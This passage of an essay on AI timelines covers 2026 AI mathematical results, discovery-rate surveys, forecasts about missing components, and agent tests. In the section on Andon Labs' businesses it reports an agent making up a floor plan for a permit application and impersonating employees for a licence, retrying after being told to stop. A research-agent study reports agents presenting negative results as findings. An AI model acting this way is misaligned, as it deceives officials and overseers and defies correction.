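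Bloom thinks people missed the construction because it required several unlikely things at once. A good mathematician had to spend a long time on the problem, try to disprove something Erdős always believed, think other number systems worth exploring, and know enough specialised number theory to see that the right ones exist. The natural first step is to replace Erdős's number system with another fixed one, but Sawin explains that any other fixed one gives essentially the same number of pairs, so nothing suggests that the choice matters. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the paper's authors, had briefly looked for a counterexample. He had thought of letting the number systems grow, but such constructions are intimidating and often don't work out.

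It is less clear how deep the idea was. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints from which an expert could reconstruct it. He suspects that the set would be fairly short for the AI's proof. The hints might be to look for a counterexample, to generalise the grid, and to let the number systems grow while keeping the primes bounded. Larry Guth and Nets Katz's earlier proof of a closely related conjecture would probably have needed many more hints. Even so, Gowers would have recommended the AI's paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, without hesitation.

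Luck is an unlikely explanation. In *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), researchers gave the problem to a multi-agent system built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, without internet access, and it reached the same central idea after 15 rounds. The researchers chose the problem knowing that it had a solution, which helped somewhat, but the model still had to work out how to solve it.

The disproof meets all the conditions for a fair test except a count of failures. Melanie Matchett Wood, one of the mathematicians who checked the disproof, warns that looking at a single success leaves out all the times AI has claimed a proof and been wrong.

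### The Jacobian conjecture and the non-sofic group

Two more results followed in the summer. The Jacobian conjecture, open since 1939, is about maps built from polynomials. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches volume near each point. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map undoes the first, so the first never sends two points to the same place.

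As Gao (2026) recounts in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, the mathematician Levent Alpöge refuted this in three dimensions on 19 July. He credited the discovery to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) gives the map, which sends (*x*, *y*, *z*) to the point with these coordinates:

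- (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
- *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
- 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). A reader can check these three values by hand. The conjecture remains open in two dimensions.

The counterexample was new and settled a question that mathematicians cared about. By October, *Alpöge's counterexample to the JC, Economic Stabilization, and Zhao's Vanishing Conjecture* (2026) had extended it to a related conjecture. The counterexample is weaker evidence of what AI can do alone. Adamczewski and Bloom note that the people behind such results tend to be mathematically sophisticated and have not published their prompts, so outsiders cannot tell how much Alpöge guided the search. Such counterexamples are also hard to find but easy to check,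 so they suit AI for the same reason that software with good tests does.

In August, OpenAI released ten results by its model Astra, including the non-sofic group. Groups are basic objects in algebra, and a sofic group is one that simpler, finite structures can approximate well. Mathematicians had long wondered whether every group is sofic, and Astra constructed one that is not. OpenAI put the total computing cost of the ten results at $2,000.

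OpenAI first claimed that nobody had made progress on the main results for at least a decade, but later corrected this. Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that Astra's key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper on groups, described the construction as "creative and at the same time elementary". Another of the ten results, on packing spheres in high dimensions, used an argument from a 2016 paper without citing it. A co-author of that paper called this research misconduct.

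### Counting the failures

For the research organisation Epoch AI, Adamczewski and Bloom have run the closest thing to a controlled test. From 652 open Erdős problems, Bloom chose 68 conjectures interesting enough that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. It had no internet access or human help and had to write its proof in Lean. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the conjectures, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

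Alpöge had used Claude Fable 5 for the Jacobian conjecture weeks earlier. The same model can seem to make historic discoveries or to fail completely, depending on whether one counts announcements or attempts. Personal experience is no more reliable, since a mathematician who tried Astra on twenty of the 68 conjectures, chosen at random, would have had about an even chance of seeing it fail on all of them.

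Extra attempts, some with larger budgets, brought Astra's total to five solved conjectures. Astra disproved one from 1931 that Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem". The whole effort cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solution, and all 172 attempts at other conjectures on the list failed. However, Astra succeeded on every attempt at two of the five, and its six disproofs of one conjecture used three different arguments. These results look more like a repeatable ability on a small share of problems than like luck.

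Three of the five solutions are proofs. In May, Gowers was relieved that the unit distance result was a counterexample, because he could imagine a computer finding one by luck, without deep insight. That reason for relief applies less to proofs, but experts have not yet worked through these three and cannot say how much in them is new.

OpenAI made its largest release on 6 October 2026, publishing 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. It withdrew three within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error in one had also affected the other two. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* adds that OpenAI revised another 14. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that only about 42% of the main results came with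 a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the rest to be correct or fixable, though some may contain serious errors.

Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands. If the model failed on at least 2,000, its success rate was at most 16%. That would still be remarkable if the problems were hard, but outsiders can't judge their difficulty without the list.

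Some of OpenAI's other claims are even harder to assess. In September it published a solution to one case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and carries a million-dollar prize. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the problem, accused the company of accessing their data and using their ideas. OpenAI denied it. If the accusation is true, the result fails the condition that no human supply the key step. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* also describes a Cambridge-led study which found that the proof's Lean code does not match the written paper, though the lead researcher thinks the code contains a valid solution.

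On 26 October, OpenAI claimed three more results. It released a proof of the Kakeya conjecture, a geometric problem about rotating a needle in as little space as possible, and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how slow some computations must be. It withheld a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics underlying physics, while a committee of physicists decides what to do with it. Forecasters should probably give the withheld proof very little weight until someone outside OpenAI has read it.

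### Whether discovery has sped up

In its survey, METR examined whether discoveries of any kind, by people or machines, became more frequent around January 2026. This approach avoids judging individual results. The table shows some of the survey's figures.

| Series | Before 2026 | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities in cURL | 9 in 2025 | 36 by 24 June |
| Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL | 6 in 2025 | 39 by 5 August |
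| Vulnerabilities in Firefox | 210 in 2025 | 342 by 4 August |
| New combinatorics preprints | 368 a month in 2025 | 743 in July |
| Solutions to Ben Green's 100 open problems | Just under 2 a year, 2019–2025 | 3, one of them partial |
| Strength of the chess program Stockfish | About 50 rating points a year since 2013 | No clear change |

Discoveries of software vulnerabilities have risen most sharply. At an annualized rate, people and AI tools were finding vulnerabilities in cURL, a program for transferring data, about eight times as fast as in 2025, and in the encryption library OpenSSL about eleven times as fast. However, METR counts any advance in public knowledge as a discovery. Finding a vulnerability takes skill and patience but rarely a new idea, because it usually means searching a lot of code for a familiar kind of mistake. The rise may also partly reflect how much people are spending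 on the search.

METR thinks an acceleration in mathematics is likely but hard to measure. Preprints are easy to count, but their number is a poor measure of quality, and the lists of famous problems are too short to give a reliable rate. In 2026, AI helped resolve three problems from five such lists, including the Jacobian conjecture and the non-sofic half of one of Green's problems.

METR found no clear acceleration in optimisation, which means making algorithms faster or more efficient. It looked at seven series, including a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. AI had contributed five improvements to that contest, which made up a fairly small share of the overall progress. This finding matters more for timelines than the other two, because better algorithms are a large part of what makes AI improve. METR finds the result puzzling and suggests that AI companies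 may be keeping such discoveries to themselves. AI agents collected and analysed all the data, so some of the figures may be wrong.

### Research without a fixed target

Most research lacks the clear criterion of success that a mathematical conjecture has. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on research without such a criterion. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a top AI conference, and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 in model usage, further credits for experiments, and full access to the web. The original authors then reviewed its paper as they would a conference submission.

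They rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help and had proposed directions close to those the authors had taken. But they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented the negative results as real findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. When AI reviewers pointed out weaknesses, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments.

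Originality was one paper's highest mark (3 out of 4) and the other's joint highest (2 out of 4), though the reviewers thought the work built mainly on earlier research. The agents failed mainly because they could not tell a good result from a poor one or recognise when to start again. This fits Redwood Research's finding that its system spent most of its time on small adjustments.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew they were reading an AI's work. Repeating the test on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol produced almost all the same failures, so it is less likely that one model or its software caused them. Nobody has published the same test with Astra. Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures on which GPT-5.6 Sol scored zero, so it may not be safe to assume that Astra, the newer model, would fail this test too.

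### Whether recombination counts

The main objection to the mathematical results is that they recombine known techniques. The unit distance disproof draws on at least three earlier lines of work in number theory, and Astra's group combined two recent papers. *Scientific American* concluded that the model succeeded through superhuman patience in assembling the pieces, without any profound intellectual leap.

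This seems a fair description of those two results, but it is weaker as a defence of the argument from absence, because most human research also recombines existing ideas. Adamczewski and Bloom observe that solutions to open problems often synthesise existing ideas, and that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change in method that everybody had missed. Litt gives two human examples, Zeev Dvir's proof of the finite field Kakeya conjecture and Hao Huang's proof of the sensitivity conjecture. Both proofs were short and clever, and nobody values them less for that. Wyeth had also complained in 2025 that LLMs made no novel *connections*, but linking number theory to a puzzle about points in the plane is a novel connection.

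A sceptic can set a higher standard and require human-level AI to create new concepts and theories. Andrew Wiles had to develop new tools to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, and other mathematicians could then use them. Bloom noted that the unit distance disproof introduced no powerful new tools of that kind. In May 2026, the AI engineer François Charton told *Physics World* that building theories was "completely out of reach right now" for AI. The standard is reasonable, but most mathematicians never build a major theory, so it describes the best human researchers better than it describes human-level AI.

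AI models may be able to help mathematicians understand a solution as well as find one. After Alpöge posted his counterexample, mathematicians spent some time working out why it worked. *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line* (2026) traces one of the first geometric explanations to a comment posted a day later. The commenter had also used AI to find the explanation.

### What is left of the argument

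The claim that AI models make no discoveries was false by May 2026 at the latest. Wyeth's standard was an open conjecture that nobody had invented for the test, and the unit distance conjecture, which was eighty years old, met it. Anyone who had moved their median date for human-level AI later solely because of that claim should move it earlier again.

The narrower claim that AI models produce few new concepts has not been refuted. Nobody has yet identified a definition or theory that a model produced and other researchers widely adopted. The evidence is incomplete, because experts can take a long time to distinguish a new idea from repackaged old ones, and they have had only weeks to study the Kakeya proof and the 722 manuscripts.

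The claim that models are weak at choosing research questions has not been refuted either, mostly because few people have tested it. Epoch AI gave its models conjectures to settle, and Kirgis and colleagues also supplied the questions. The models' failure to design useful tests for METR is some direct evidence of weakness. But several mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model posed some of the problems in the 722 manuscripts itself, because the problems were too specific or too contrary to expert opinion for anyone at the company to have thought of them. *Infobae* reports that *Scientific American* asked OpenAI about this and got no answer.

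Neither surviving claim gives a date by itself, and recent history shows the risk of inferring one. In early 2026, *Scientific American* judged AI "nowhere near being able to solve major open problems in math". About three months later, an AI model disproved the unit distance conjecture. Gowers expects AI to become good at building theories and asking interesting questions soon, though he calls this a guess. The first claim would be false if specialists started using a concept from an AI model in their own papers, and the second would be false if they dropped other work to pursue a research question from one.

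## Estimating how long missing components will take to find

A forecaster who thinks AI models lack a component of human-level intelligence, such as the ability to invent new concepts, still has to estimate how long it will take someone to build a model that has it. Other components often said to be missing are learning on the job, learning from few examples, and a world model, which is an internal picture of how things work that a system can use to predict what will happen next.

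A forecaster who uses a missing component to argue for a date in the 2030s or 2040s has to believe that the component is necessary, that more data and computing power won't supply it, and that researchers will need years to find it. The date depends mainly on how long the search takes, but most of the debate about missing components is about the first two claims.

### Patel on learning on the job

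In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel argued that the most important missing component is continual learning, the ability to keep improving with practice. He had spent over a hundred hours building tools from language models to help produce his podcast. He rated the models 5 out of 10 at simple jobs such as tidying transcripts, and they did not improve. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things and working out what his audience liked. A model could pick up some of his preferences during a session, but it lost them afterward.

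Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving the next student written notes on what went wrong. No notes would be good enough. Some AI products do something similar by summarising a long session and continuing from the summary. Patel found that a coding model would sometimes undo an improvement he had worked hard on because the summary left out the reason for it.

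He gives a 50% chance that by 2032 AI will learn on the job as easily and quickly as a person in any white-collar work. He sees no obvious way to add this ability to current models, but seven years seemed a long time to him because GPT-1 had come out only seven years earlier. His date for a smaller milestone, doing a small business's taxes from start to finish, is 2028. He thought AI's use of computers was at about the level of GPT-2, and it took four years to get from GPT-2 to GPT-4. In both cases he therefore assumes that the missing ability will be developed about as fast as language models improved, which effectively extrapolates a capability trend.

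Patel's forecast also depends on growth in the computing power used to train leading models, which he thinks cannot continue at its recent pace past 2030. After that, progress would have to come mostly from better algorithms, so the chance of success in any one year would fall sharply. He therefore takes 2028 seriously but also thinks the world could look fairly normal into the 2040s.

In two replies, little of the disagreement is about what AI lacks. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, also had a median estimate of roughly 2032 for when AI's effects would become dramatic, but he doubted that learning on the job needs a separate invention. People mostly learn by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. Reinforcement learning works the same way, but models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt. Greenblatt thought both weaknesses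 were a matter of degree and already shrinking.

Kokotajlo agreed with much of the essay but gave a 50% chance of human-like learning by the end of 2028. He expected AI to automate coding first and then speed up the research that would solve continual learning. His estimate is about four years earlier than Patel's because he expected research to go faster.

### Whether Karpathy changed his date

In one of the most quoted long forecasts, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, said in October 2025 that AGI was still a decade away, as the blogger thezvi summarises in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*. Karpathy compared AI agents to employees or interns who mostly could not do the job because they lacked intelligence and context. He expected a "decade of agents" because so much work remained. According to Fortune (2025), he considered himself five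 to ten times more pessimistic than many public predictions.

Karpathy's estimate of a decade points to 2035. It was a judgement about the amount of work left, and his opinion of agents changed within two months. The Decoder reports that he thought coding agents had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" in December 2025, and Fortune (2026) also gives December as his tipping point. By March 2026 he had more or less stopped writing code by hand, and in May he joined Anthropic's pretraining team, according to 凤凰网's *Karpathy：全球见过AI真实能力的，只有5000人* (2026), a Chinese news report. In October he wrote that AI could finish in weeks some work that would have taken leading professionals years. Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents* quotes him saying that a few professionals feel "the vertigo of the curve going vertical".

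Karpathy gave no new date for AGI in any of these statements. An earlier date would be consistent with what he now says about agents, but it would be a guess. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* reports that in February 2026 he thought agents still needed people for direction, judgement and ideas. It is probably best to cite 2035 as his view in October 2025 rather than his current one.

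### Similar gaps, different dates

In April 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, named continual learning, memory, reasoning and consistency as problems still to solve, a list that overlaps heavily with Patel's. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that he thought AGI might be five to ten years away in December 2025, suggested around 2030 in May 2026, and said two to three years in October. The article attributes some of his growing confidence to progress in agents. He has also admitted that some of his urgent language was meant to make governments and the public take AI more seriously, so his dates may be a little early.

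Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on reducing existential risk, thinks much more is missing. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate with Abram Demski, he argues that a powerful mind needs many algorithmic ideas and that people have found only a few unimpressive ones. Evolution found the ideas behind human minds through a vast search with very rich feedback. Children form most of their concepts themselves (they work out what a chair is, then learn the word), whereas he thinks language models mainly copy concepts from their data. He earlier put his median for AGI at around 2075, with a 3% to 10% chance of it arriving within ten to fifteen years. He stressed that these were rough guesses because he knew little about how many ideas were needed.

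Demski agreed that models at the time were bad at novel tasks and needed far more data than people do, but he still gave about a 50% chance of AI that rapidly improves itself by 2029. One reason was the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers train language models on roughly as much text as a child hears. With a few design changes and repeated passes over the data, these models had reached about the level of GPT-2. This suggested to Demski that the need for so much data was not a fundamental limit.

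An attendee at a related live debate suggested that the list of gaps might never end, with each fix uncovering another problem. Demski replied that AI companies can fail and try again, so they can keep fixing problems one at a time. This is a good reason to expect eventual success, but it doesn't show how long each repair will take. Demski's own median estimate for the arrival of superintelligence was decades away after he talked to Benson-Tilsen and less than ten years away after he talked to Kokotajlo.

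| Forecaster | Missing component | Stated date | Basis for the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel, June 2025 | Learning on the job | 2032 | Comparison with the seven years since GPT-1 |
| Karpathy, October 2025 | Enough intelligence and context to work as an employee | About 2035 | Judgement of the work left |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | Continual learning, memory, reasoning, consistency | 2028 or 2029 | Judgement, partly from progress in agents |
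| Benson-Tilsen, before the debate with Demski | Many algorithmic ideas, especially for originality | About 2075 | Guess about how many ideas remain |

### Dating a new paradigm by the age of the last one

Other critics say where they think AI took a wrong turn. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who favours world models, thinks the first AGI may use deep learning but won't be a large language model. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, expects the first AGI to combine deep learning with something else. Scott Alexander describes both positions in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026) and estimates how long a new paradigm might take.

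Alexander uses Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb that something that has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. If the last advance of a given size came *t* years ago, the chance that the next one is more than *s* years away is *t*/(*t* + *s*). The median wait is therefore *t*, and there is a 25% chance of waiting less than a third of *t*. The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the next advance of that size has a median date of 2035 and a 25% chance of arriving within three years. Modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, was sixteen years old, so the next advance of that size has a median date of 2042 and a 25% chance of arriving within about five years.

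The same formula gives a 25% chance that the next transformer will take more than 27 years, and a 25% chance that the next deep learning will take more than 48. Alexander focuses on the shorter waits because he wants to show that a missing paradigm is no reason to stop worrying that AI will arrive soon. A median estimate should also take the longer waits into account.

The result depends on how big the missing advance is. Alexander's list of landmarks also includes chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning, and he dates it to 2024. If continual learning needs only an advance of that size, the formula gives 2028. The multi-layer perceptron, an early kind of neural network from 1967, is at the other extreme and gives 2085. LeCun's position best fits an advance the size of the transformer, but nobody can measure how big an advance is before finding it.

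Alexander doubts that getting a new paradigm to work would add much time. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but AI companies spent most of those years scaling up, and they now have the computers. He also thinks growth in the number of researchers should at least make up for ideas getting harder to find. Both points are plausible, though the first assumes the new paradigm would run well on hardware bought for the old one.

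### The Median Group's count of insights

The Median Group, a small research group, tried a more systematic method in 2018. It listed the major insights in the history of AI, back to Han dynasty China, and built a model based on the assumption that AI progresses by accumulating insights. The user guesses what share of the necessary insights people have already found. The model estimates the pace of discovery by fitting a straight line to the insights since 1945 that the group judged at least as significant as the LSTM, a neural network design for handling sequences such as text.

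In a simplified version of this estimate, the number of insights found rises steadily from zero in 1945 for 82 years, until the start of 2027. If those insights are 90% of the total needed, the remaining 10% take another nine years, which gives 2036. If they are 80%, the rest take about twenty years, which gives 2047. If they are 50%, the date is 2109. A forecaster whose median is in the 2030s or 2040s must therefore believe that people have already found roughly four-fifths or more of what is needed.

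Epoch AI reviewed the full model and reports a 4% chance of transformative or general AI by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 15% by 2100, with the median date after the year 3000. If the count again starts from zero in 1945, those probabilities imply that the median share of discoveries already made was only about 4% or 5%. This low share comes from the model's starting assumption, a Pareto distribution that allows for an enormous total number of discoveries, and not from the list of discoveries itself.

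Epoch AI's staff gave this model 3% of the weight when they rated how much they trusted five explicit models. Epoch AI also questions the assumption that insights arrive at a constant rate, since the easiest ones may have come first or more researchers may find them faster. The model is still useful for working backwards from a forecast, for example to find what share of the necessary insights someone with a median of 2045 must think is already known.

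### Waiting for ideas that arrive at random

A forecaster can avoid guessing a share by guessing the number of ideas still missing. Suppose that major ideas arrive at random, one every five years on average, and that AI needs *k* more of them. The chance of still waiting after *t* years is

e^(−*t*/5) × [1 + *t*/5 + (*t*/5)²/2! + … + (*t*/5)^(*k*−1)/(*k*−1)!]

For two missing ideas, this reduces to e^(−*t*/5) × (1 + *t*/5), which falls to 50% after 8.4 years. That median is shorter than the average wait of ten years because a few waits are very long. The table counts from the start of 2027.

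| Ideas missing | Median wait | Median date | Median date if research goes twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 years | 2030 | 2028 |
| 2 | 8.4 years | 2035 | 2031 |
| 3 | 13.4 years | 2040 | 2033 |
| 4 | 18.4 years | 2045 | 2036 |
| 6 | 28.4 years | 2055 | 2041 |

Each extra idea adds about five years, so a forecaster who can't say whether two or four ideas are missing can't choose between 2035 and 2045. Even someone sure that two are missing should be quite unsure about the date, because the 80% interval runs from late 2029 to 2046.

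A better calculation includes uncertainty about the number of missing ideas. If one, two, three and four missing ideas are equally likely, the median is mid-2037 and the 80% interval runs from 2029 to 2052. Adding a 20% chance that nothing is missing and human-level AI will come in the next few years moves the median to 2034. Benson-Tilsen has suggested mixing distributions of this kind, adjusted for how many people will be doing original research.

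The rate of one landmark every five years roughly matches Alexander's list for recent decades, which includes three further landmarks in the fourteen years after 2010. Counting from the 1950s, the same list has a landmark about every fourteen years. At that rate, finding two missing ideas would take until 2050, and finding four would take until 2078. The two calculations differ only in the period used to set the rate.

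The table assumes that ideas are found one after another, so the expected wait grows in proportion to the number missing. But separate teams could work on continual learning, memory and world models at the same time. If each idea took five years on average and people searched for all of them at once, the median date for finding them all would be 2033 if two were missing and 2036 if four were. Benson-Tilsen expects many insights to depend on earlier ones. If he is right, hiring more people would not help much, and the table's assumption is the better one.

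All these dates estimate when the last idea will be found, and making it work takes longer. Patel points out that OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, two years after it launched GPT-4. He took this as a warning about how long harder problems would take. But people also said language models lacked reasoning, and two years is much less than the seven he allowed for continual learning.

### Lists made with hindsight

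Lists of past insights are made up of ideas that worked. A researcher in 2016 could not have known that the transformer would belong on one, and might have listed several missing components that turned out not to matter. The most recent years are the most useful for a forecast, but the pace of discovery in those years is the least certain, because an important idea from 2025 may still look minor and a fashionable one may end up forgotten.

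The count of missing components is even less reliable because forecasters can list the same gap as one component or several. Hassabis lists continual learning and memory separately, but a single invention might supply both. Benson-Tilsen has warned of the opposite mistake, treating any technique with the right name as the full ability. An assistant that saves notes about its user has a kind of memory, but Patel would not accept that it learns on the job. He expects a broken early version of continual learning to appear long before a good one, so forecasters may disagree for years about whether this component is still missing.

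### Useful agents without the missing components

The argument had a fairly clear test in late 2025. Several of Patel's guests had said that AI would not do significant jobs without continual learning, much higher reliability or some other major change of design. Then Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, and programmers found they could leave it to work on substantial projects alone. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin says he knows of no progress on any of the supposed blockers in that period. He attributes the improvement to companies using more data and computing power, and to models becoming less likely to make a mistake at each step of a long job.

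If an agent must get 100 steps right in a row and succeeds at each one 99% of the time, it finishes 37% of its jobs. At 99.9%, it finishes 90%. To a user, the first agent appears to lack a basic ability that the second has. A gap in what AI can do is therefore weak evidence that a new idea is needed, because a small improvement in an existing ability may be enough to close it.

Benjamin Todd's forecasting record supports the same conclusion. In March 2025 he predicted that the methods then driving progress would all keep working through 2028. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that they have so far, and that progress was faster than he forecast.

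This evidence refutes the claim that useful agents need continual learning. But human-level AI is harder to build than a useful agent, and coding suits current training methods unusually well because a computer can check whether a program works. A model can therefore practise on huge numbers of problems and learn from each result. Wiblin says nobody outside the companies knows how much this practice improves work that a computer can't check. Human-level AI may need no new component if the improvement is large, but with only a small improvement, AI could become superhuman at programming and remain mediocre at running a small business.

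### The café, the shop and other messy work

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, put AI in charge of two real businesses. Wiblin describes how they were doing by July 2026. At a café in Stockholm, an agent called Mona hired two baristas, managed them over Slack and arranged electricity and broadband. It also ordered 120 eggs, though the café had no way to cook them, and sometimes missed the deadline for ordering food. It made up the café's floor plan for a permit application. It impersonated an Andon Labs employee to try to get an alcohol licence, and when told to stop, it tried again under another employee's name. The café sold about $10,400 worth of coffee and pastries, while its bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months.

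The San Francisco shop has an agent called Luna that runs on Claude. Luna handled day-to-day operations reasonably well but almost entirely neglected long-term strategy. After about three months, the balance had dropped from $94,000 to $64,000, mostly because of rent.

These losses are limited evidence of poor management, because most new cafés fail under human owners too, and Andon Labs didn't run a second café with a human manager for comparison. The mistakes are better evidence, because a competent manager might lose $16,000 in two months but would probably not invent a floor plan.

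AA-Briefcase, a benchmark released in mid-2026, is closer to ordinary office work. It gives models about a month of work in areas such as product management, with thousands of disorganised files and people who want conflicting things. Claude Fable 5 did best but fully completed a task only about 3% of the time. This standard is strict, since one missed requirement counts as failure, but an employee has to meet most of a job's requirements most of the time. By comparison, Redwood Research had found that models could already do months of software work when the result was easy to check.

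Models do much better when someone has defined the task clearly. On GDPval, OpenAI's set of computer-based tasks from 44 professions, the best models beat human professionals about 40% of the time in September 2025. By July 2026, graders preferred the human's answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time. AI did the later grading, which may have inflated the models' scores. Even so, the contrast with AA-Briefcase suggests that models struggle to decide what to do and keep track of it over weeks, since they usually do well on the individual pieces.

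It is harder to say whether this difficulty requires a new idea. In Vending-Bench 2, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine. Over a year of AI progress, the best models' final balance rose from about $1,000 to about $10,000. Vending-Bench 2 estimates that a good human player would make over $60,000. Another tenfold rise would take models past that without anyone finding a missing component. But the winning strategy involves bargaining with suppliers until the stock is almost free, so success might not carry over to a real shop.

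Wiblin regards messy work as the main reason to expect AGI later, and notes that no existing test shows whether AI is improving faster on messy work or on clean work. Forecasters need that comparison because a gap between the two that is closing on its own will delay human-level AI by a few years at most, while a gap that stays open as models grow would be good evidence that a component is missing.

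### Whether AI is speeding up the search

In the waiting-time table, doubling the speed of research moves the date for four missing ideas from 2045 to 2036, a bigger change than removing one of the ideas would make. Kokotajlo's answer to Patel depends on a speed-up of this kind.

Anthropic published some of the most detailed evidence in June 2026. Claude was writing 80% of the code the company merged, and each employee was shipping eight times as much code as eighteen months earlier. Claude's success rate on the harder open-ended programming tasks had risen from 10% to about 75% in nine months.

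Producing code faster speeds up AI research less than proportionally, because coding is only part of the work. If AI made coding instant, research would go a third faster if coding had been a quarter of the work, and twice as fast if it had been half. Wiblin doubts that even unlimited instant code would necessarily double the speed of Anthropic's research.

Evidence about choosing research directions would be more relevant to missing ideas. Anthropic looked at cases where its researchers thought they had taken a wrong turn, and found that Claude Mythos would have suggested a better direction 64% of the time. Where the researchers thought they had chosen well, the figure was 20%. The 64% is less impressive than it looks, because the company had selected the cases for human error and AI models judged which direction was better. The 20% may be more interesting if it holds up, since a better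 idea in one decision out of five would be useful, though still far from inventing continual learning.

Anthropic also tracks its models on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. When Mythos Preview came out, the index showed about six months of progress in three months, twice the earlier rate. Over the next two months, while Anthropic's staff used Mythos heavily in their research, progress returned to that earlier rate. Wiblin thinks the jump came from the model's size, reportedly about five times that of its predecessors. Two measurements two months apart are too few to establish whether progress has sped up, but they show no sustained doubling.

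METR's findings are mixed as well, with no clear acceleration in improving algorithms but some signs of faster research at Anthropic.

Past productivity gains are another reason for caution. An AI researcher told Wiblin that some work that took a year of a PhD a decade ago would now take an afternoon, thanks largely to shared code. Anthropic's research staff had also grown from tens to thousands, yet progress had stayed roughly steady, presumably because the remaining problems were harder and experiments needed more computing power. AI agents could add a great deal of labour without adding any chips, and Anthropic seems to think computing power matters more to its research than the number of staff.

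A forecaster can include a partial speed-up without assuming that AI will soon do all the research. If the search for ideas speeds up by a third from the start of 2027, the median for two missing ideas moves from 2035 to 2033, and the median for four moves from 2045 to 2040. If the pace stays the same until 2030 and then doubles, the medians are 2032 and 2037. On these assumptions, someone who expects research to double in speed by 2030 would have a median in the mid-2040s only if they thought that about seven major ideas were missing.

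## Estimating the training needed from brains and evolution

Forecasters who don't know how many new ideas human-level AI requires can instead estimate how much computation it took to produce a human mind. The brain is proof that general intelligence is possible, so they can use that figure to estimate when an AI company will be able to afford as much computation.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) credits the method to three people who compared computers with the number of operations a brain performs each second. The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the AI researcher Shane Legg each predicted the late 2020s. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated the computation needed to train a brain rather than to run one, as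 the earlier three had. Her draft report on "biological anchors" was probably the most influential timelines forecast of the early 2020s.

Cotra forecast transformative AI, meaning a model that, once many copies of it were running, would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an interview about her report, she describes this as economic growth ten times faster. Transformative AI is a higher bar than human-level AI, so her dates are probably a little late for human-level AI.

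### From a brain to a training requirement

The unit of computation is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. According to a 2022 summary by Epoch AI, Cotra used six anchors, each a different estimate of how much computation "trained" the human brain.

The lifetime anchor is the computation a brain performs in its first 32 years, or about a billion seconds. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, a common estimate, the total is about 10²⁴ operations. Cotra's median was ten thousand times higher, partly because the things people build are usually much less efficient than nature at first, and partly because a low figure would have implied that AlphaStar, a program that played the video game StarCraft II, had a good chance of being transformative.

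For the evolution anchor, Cotra added up the computation of every nervous system since the first neurons. She assumed about 10²¹ creatures alive at any time, each with roughly the brain of a nematode worm, and arrived at 10⁴¹ FLOP. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a review of criticisms of this estimate, uses the same figure.

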